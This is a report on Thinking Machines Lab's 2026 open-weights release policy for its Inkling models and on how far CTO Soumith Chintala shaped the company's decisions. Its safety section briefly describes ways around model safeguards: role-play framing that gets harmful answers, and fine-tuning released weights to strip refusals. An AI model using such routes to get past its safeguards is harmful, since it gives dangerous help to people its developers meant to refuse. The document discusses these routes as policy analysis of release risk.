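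The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them. These versions did no better than existing open models on weapons and hacking tasks. The company and its testers concluded that the models either added no meaningful new abilities or had safeguards about as good as those of rival models.

The fine-tuning test is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on the safeguards staying in place. But the company describes training the models to comply, not to get better at dangerous tasks. An attacker with the weights and suitable data could try both. The company also published few numbers from the tests for dangerous abilities, so outsiders mostly have to trust its account of the results.

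In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines Lab admits that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests disguised as role-play, and recommends adding filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to catch them. Filters make sense for a business with a public chatbot, but they won't stop someone who runs the model at home and wants the harmful answer.

### How it handled Inkling 2 Small

The company has held back the weights of two of its four models at launch:

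| Model | First announced | Weights released |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July, as a preview | 30 July |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | Planned for the following week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 20 November |

Thinking Machines Lab wrote the policy the day after releasing Inkling-Small, so it had already been using something similar. It followed the policy explicitly for Inkling 2 Small. It put the model on Tinker with closed weights and said it intended to release them under Apache 2.0 the next week, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model but not download what they had trained, which is the kind of renting the company warned against in its July statement. The delay also benefited the company by making Tinker the main place to use the new model.

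It is unclear whether the weights came out in the week of 9 November, as scheduled. By about 21 November, Ollama's page for Inkling 2 Mini was using an image filed under Inkling 2 Small, so Ollama had probably listed Inkling 2 Small too. This is weak evidence that the weights were released, because Ollama offers some models only through its cloud service, not for download.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough

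Supporters of full openness could object that the delay achieved little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, had already outscored Inkling 2 Small on a software engineering test, so attackers had a strong alternative. The delay did affect honest customers who wanted to run their fine-tuned models elsewhere. Staged access also lets the company decide who counts as a trusted defender, the kind of central control it criticises in its July statement.

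A short delay still seems reasonable, because the company can release weights later but can't recall them. Two models can also both be good at ordinary programming without being equally dangerous, so the company needed its own tests to compare their risks.

The argument that the policy isn't cautious enough is stronger. Thinking Machines announced its target release week before the outside tests were finished, which suggests it expected the model to pass. A week or so of public access also gives defenders very little time to find and fix weaknesses, although the company could have given some of them access earlier.

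Comparing each model with existing open models can also let risk build up. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 50 on a test of harmful abilities, and every developer considers a 2-point increase too small to matter. Ten releases, each 2 points above the last, would raise the score to 70 without any developer thinking it had added much risk. Thinking Machines calls this comparison important but not sufficient, and also considers whether a model makes dangerous abilities easier to use. But it hasn't set a level of danger at which it would keep the weights closed regardless of what its competitors had released.

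Two reports on open models in general recommend a tiered approach to releasing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when the conditions for safe release are unclear. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

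Thinking Machines' plan has a lot in common with these proposals, but the company has not yet said what evidence would lead it to move a model to the next stage or to stop, though it has promised a more detailed framework. For now it sets the standard, judges the results and profits from the release, and its outside testers have no stated power to block a model.

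## What is known of Chintala's own part in these decisions?

Little has been made public about Chintala's work as CTO, and none of it links him to a particular decision. Murati can overrule everyone else at the company, and she and her staff had planned much of what the company did in 2026 before he became CTO. Of these decisions, he is most likely to have influenced the release of the company's own model weights, but the evidence is circumstantial.

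### What he has said and done as CTO

Smol AI, a newsletter that summarises AI news and online discussion, keeps an index of the issues that mention Chintala. Only two date from his time as CTO. The first, from May 2026, covers the preview of interaction models, the company's system for live conversation. It tags Chintala and the chief scientist, John Schulman, among others, but its summary reports nothing Chintala said. The second covers the release of the Inkling model in July, when Murati, Chintala, Schulman and Lilian Weng drew attention to its open weights, customisation and practical uses.

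So he publicly supported releasing Inkling's weights. But executives nearly always praise their company's products, and the other three made similar points, so this is little help in working out who first wanted to release the weights.

Chintala lists dozens of talks and podcasts on his website, none of them from 2026. The latest podcast, from July 2025, is about scaling AI infrastructure. The list is undated and he built the page with AI tools, so he may well have given talks or interviews as CTO that it leaves out.

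The company's own posts also give little information about Chintala's part in these decisions. Schulman, Horace He and Kevin Lu signed their research posts in 2025, but in July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab published the Inkling launch post and its statement on customisable AI under the company's name.

Even less is known about his part in hiring. The newsletter article *Inside Thinking Machines Lab's Talent Blitz* names Murati and Chintala in its title and describes an aggressive campaign to recruit from Meta and OpenAI. The article is undated, and its title is poor evidence that he recruited anyone himself, though his reputation may have attracted engineers.

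Chintala may have done more than the short public record shows. At PyTorch he let maintainers decide most questions about their own parts of the code. In 2024 he praised SpaceX's efficient approach to research and its lack of bureaucracy, according to Smol AI. If he runs Thinking Machines' technical work in the same way, few decisions will have his name on them.

### Who else sets the direction

Murati has the most formal power. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the board carries enough weight to give her a majority. Founders' shares also carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones, so founders holding 5% of the shares would have about 84% of the votes. Chintala is not a founder, so he presumably doesn't have these extra votes.

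His authority as CTO therefore depends on what Murati chooses to delegate. In the week she appointed him, three senior colleagues asked her to give his predecessor, Barret Zoph, the final say on technical matters, and she fired Zoph two days later. She probably did not then give Chintala that power.

Murati also presents the company's plans in public. She spoke for the company when it announced the Nvidia agreement in March. In June she explained the interaction models at the Bloomberg Tech conference, according to CEO Interviews' *Thinking Machines CEO Mira Murati on Building Interaction Models* (2026). A photo caption in Fortune's copy of Ghaffary's report (2026) called Inkling "her own AI model". Chief executives usually present their company's plans, so this doesn't show that Chintala had little influence.

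Schulman has been more visible on research. Built In reports that he said on the podcast of Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, that Thinking Machines would release its own models in 2026, let Tinker handle more than text, and eventually offer fine-tuning tools for people with limited technical knowledge. Tinker began accepting images on 12 December 2025, so he probably made these remarks before then, at least a month before Chintala became CTO.

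The company doesn't appear to have explained how Chintala and Schulman divide their work. Their titles and backgrounds suggest that Schulman chooses the research questions while Chintala makes sure the software and computers can handle them. But many decisions in a large training run involve both research and engineering. For example, generating attempts with slightly outdated weights kept Inkling's chips busy but risked making its training unstable, so the choice would have concerned both a systems engineer and a researcher.

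Nvidia also has some influence, as a supplier and an investor. If it provides much of the money in the next funding round, as Dina reported it might, Thinking Machines will find it harder to switch to another chipmaker, whatever Chintala prefers.

### The engineers behind the infrastructure

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, gives the clearest account of the company's infrastructure work that year. It shows how easily an outsider could credit Chintala with work that others had begun.

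The interaction model handles a conversation in pieces of 200 milliseconds, or five a second, so a ten-minute conversation takes 3,000 requests. Existing programs for running language models had a lot of overhead for each request, because their developers hadn't designed them for so many small ones. The company's engineers made the server keep the conversation in GPU memory and add each new piece to the end, so it didn't have to rearrange the memory repeatedly. They then contributed a version of this feature to SGLang, a free program that many other developers use.

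In the company's tests, the interaction model took 0.40 seconds to start its turn in a conversation. Google's fastest comparable setting took 0.57 seconds, and OpenAI's newest real-time model took 1.18 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting. The model's design, as well as the serving software, probably accounts for some of this speed.

The company's contribution to the open-source project SGLang fits habits it had before Chintala joined, though he would also be expected to encourage it. The company promised in February 2025 to publish code, and Horace He released his fix for inconsistent answers that September.

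The engineers also developed Horace He's fix further. In 2025, his improved version took about 60% longer than ordinary software in a test on one GPU. By May 2026, the company had versions of the relevant operations that slowed its whole system by less than 5%. The tests were different, but the improvement was clearly large. The company was using the method to make the program that generates a model's answers agree exactly with the one that trains it, which helped with stability and finding bugs. Chintala may have given the engineers time and computers for this, but the idea came from Horace He's work before Chintala arrived.

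### What people expected, and what happened

Some early forecasts about the appointment were too vague to test. In an undated profile, The American Bazaar expected Chintala to influence the company's research direction and technological growth "in the coming years", which would fit almost any later record.

The article on the company's hiring described his appointment as a sign of a major shift in the competition between AI companies. No such shift had happened by December 2026. The company had hired many people and released good open models, but those models were still far behind the best closed ones, and Weng had left for OpenAI.

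The Decoder's January warning that investors might ask tough questions was more useful. The departures did not stop Murati from getting money from Nvidia in March. But the valuation under discussion in September, at least $40 billion, was below the $50 billion she had sought the previous autumn. Investors may have become more cautious, though they were still considering a price more than three times the company's 2025 valuation.

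Thinking Machines Lab committed far more money to computing under Chintala, but it seems too strong to say that the company turned towards infrastructure, as one might have predicted from the two CTOs' backgrounds. It had already called infrastructure a top priority at its launch. In July 2026 it listed four technical directions: training strong models, building tools to customise them, developing better interfaces and publishing research. Infrastructure supports all four but is not on the list.

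The other forecast was that the company would become weaker at post-training without Zoph. The results don't show an obvious decline. Inkling was good at following instructions, and Inkling 2 Small improved greatly on Inkling-Small, partly through reinforcement learning. The company might have done even better with Zoph, but it had Schulman, and Zoph had reportedly been in a reduced role for part of 2025.

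### Why his influence is hard to isolate

Murati may have wanted Chintala because he suited a plan she had already made. If she decided in autumn 2025 to release open weights and buy much more computing power, she would have looked for someone who believed in openness and understood large systems. The company would then have done the same things in 2026 even if he had changed no one's mind, and outsiders could not tell whether he had persuaded her.

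This explanation fits his hiring in November better than his promotion. In January Murati had to replace Zoph quickly, and Chintala already worked there and had long experience leading engineers. She may have cared more about having a credible CTO immediately than about finding the person who best fit a plan.

The timing of the company's large projects doesn't show what part Chintala played either. In May the company said it already had pre-trained models larger than its 276-billion-parameter interaction model, though they were too slow for live conversation. Before training models of that size, engineers have to collect data, choose a design and test it on smaller models, so some of this work almost certainly began before 14 January. But Chintala had been at the company since November and could have influenced that work before he became CTO.

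Thinking Machines Lab announced the Nvidia agreement just under eight weeks after Chintala's appointment. Companies probably need longer than that to agree on a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars, even when the seller is already an investor. He could still have helped with the technical terms, including the plan to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips.

It is unclear from his views whether he would have pushed for this deal. At Meta he wanted PyTorch to work well on every company's hardware, so a close partnership with one chipmaker seems a little out of character. But he had also praised the fast links between Nvidia's GPUs, and a company that trains large models has different needs from a project that supports everyone's chips.

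Comparing the main decisions of 2026 with the company's earlier plans gives a rough idea of where he had the most room to make a difference:

| Decision in 2026 | Sign of it before he joined | What he could have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Train its own models | The company announced this aim in February 2025 | Their size, design and schedule |
| Build models for live conversation | The launch plan included AI that works alongside people | The software that makes them fast enough |
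| Buy a gigawatt of Nvidia machines | Nvidia invested in 2025 | The amount and the technical terms |
| Release its own models' weights | It promised open science, but not open weights for its own models | The decision itself and the licence |
| Release a model for laptops | None known | The decision itself and the model's size |

The decision to release the weights is the most interesting case, because the company had left the question open at its launch and then hired Chintala, who had argued for open models for years. But the company already had a commercial reason to release them, because free weights could bring customers to Tinker. Nvidia and OpenAI have also released open-weights models without Chintala, so a company doesn't need an open-source advocate as CTO to do this.

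The laptop model also fits an interest he had before joining. AI Engineer describes his preference for personal AI agents that run on an always-on Mac mini, a small desktop computer. An agent needs access to messages, email, calendars and financial accounts to be useful, and he wanted users to control this private information. Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes, so it could presumably run on a Mac mini with enough memory. He had also complained that open-source voice interfaces were limited, and the company put a lot of work into voice in 2026.

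These matches may reflect Chintala's influence, but such matches are easy to find after the fact. He has worked on or spoken about infrastructure, image generation, robots, open models and personal agents, so a general AI company was likely to release something that matched one of his interests. Alibaba also offers a model of about the same size as Inkling 2 Mini, so that size was not an unusual choice.

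### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be a company plan dated before November 2025. If it already included an open-weights model under the Apache licence, Chintala can't have originated that decision as an employee. If the plan was to keep the weights private, and the company changed it soon after he arrived, he would be much more likely to have influenced the decision. Dated records of the Nvidia talks could similarly show whether the two companies had agreed on the amount of computing power before he became CTO.

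An account of a disagreement would help even more. Chintala and Murati may both have wanted open weights from the start, in which case the release doesn't show who had the power to decide. But if Chintala had wanted to release Inkling 2 Small's weights immediately while Schulman wanted to wait for outside testing, the company's decision to wait would suggest that Schulman's view, or Murati's, counted for more on safety. There is no public evidence of such a dispute.

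Open-source projects usually record who wrote each change and when, so SGLang's history may show which engineers contributed the feature for live conversation. It wouldn't show who decided to give the code away or who assigned people to write it. To establish Chintala's part, he or his colleagues would have to describe particular choices he made, ideally including some that his colleagues had opposed.
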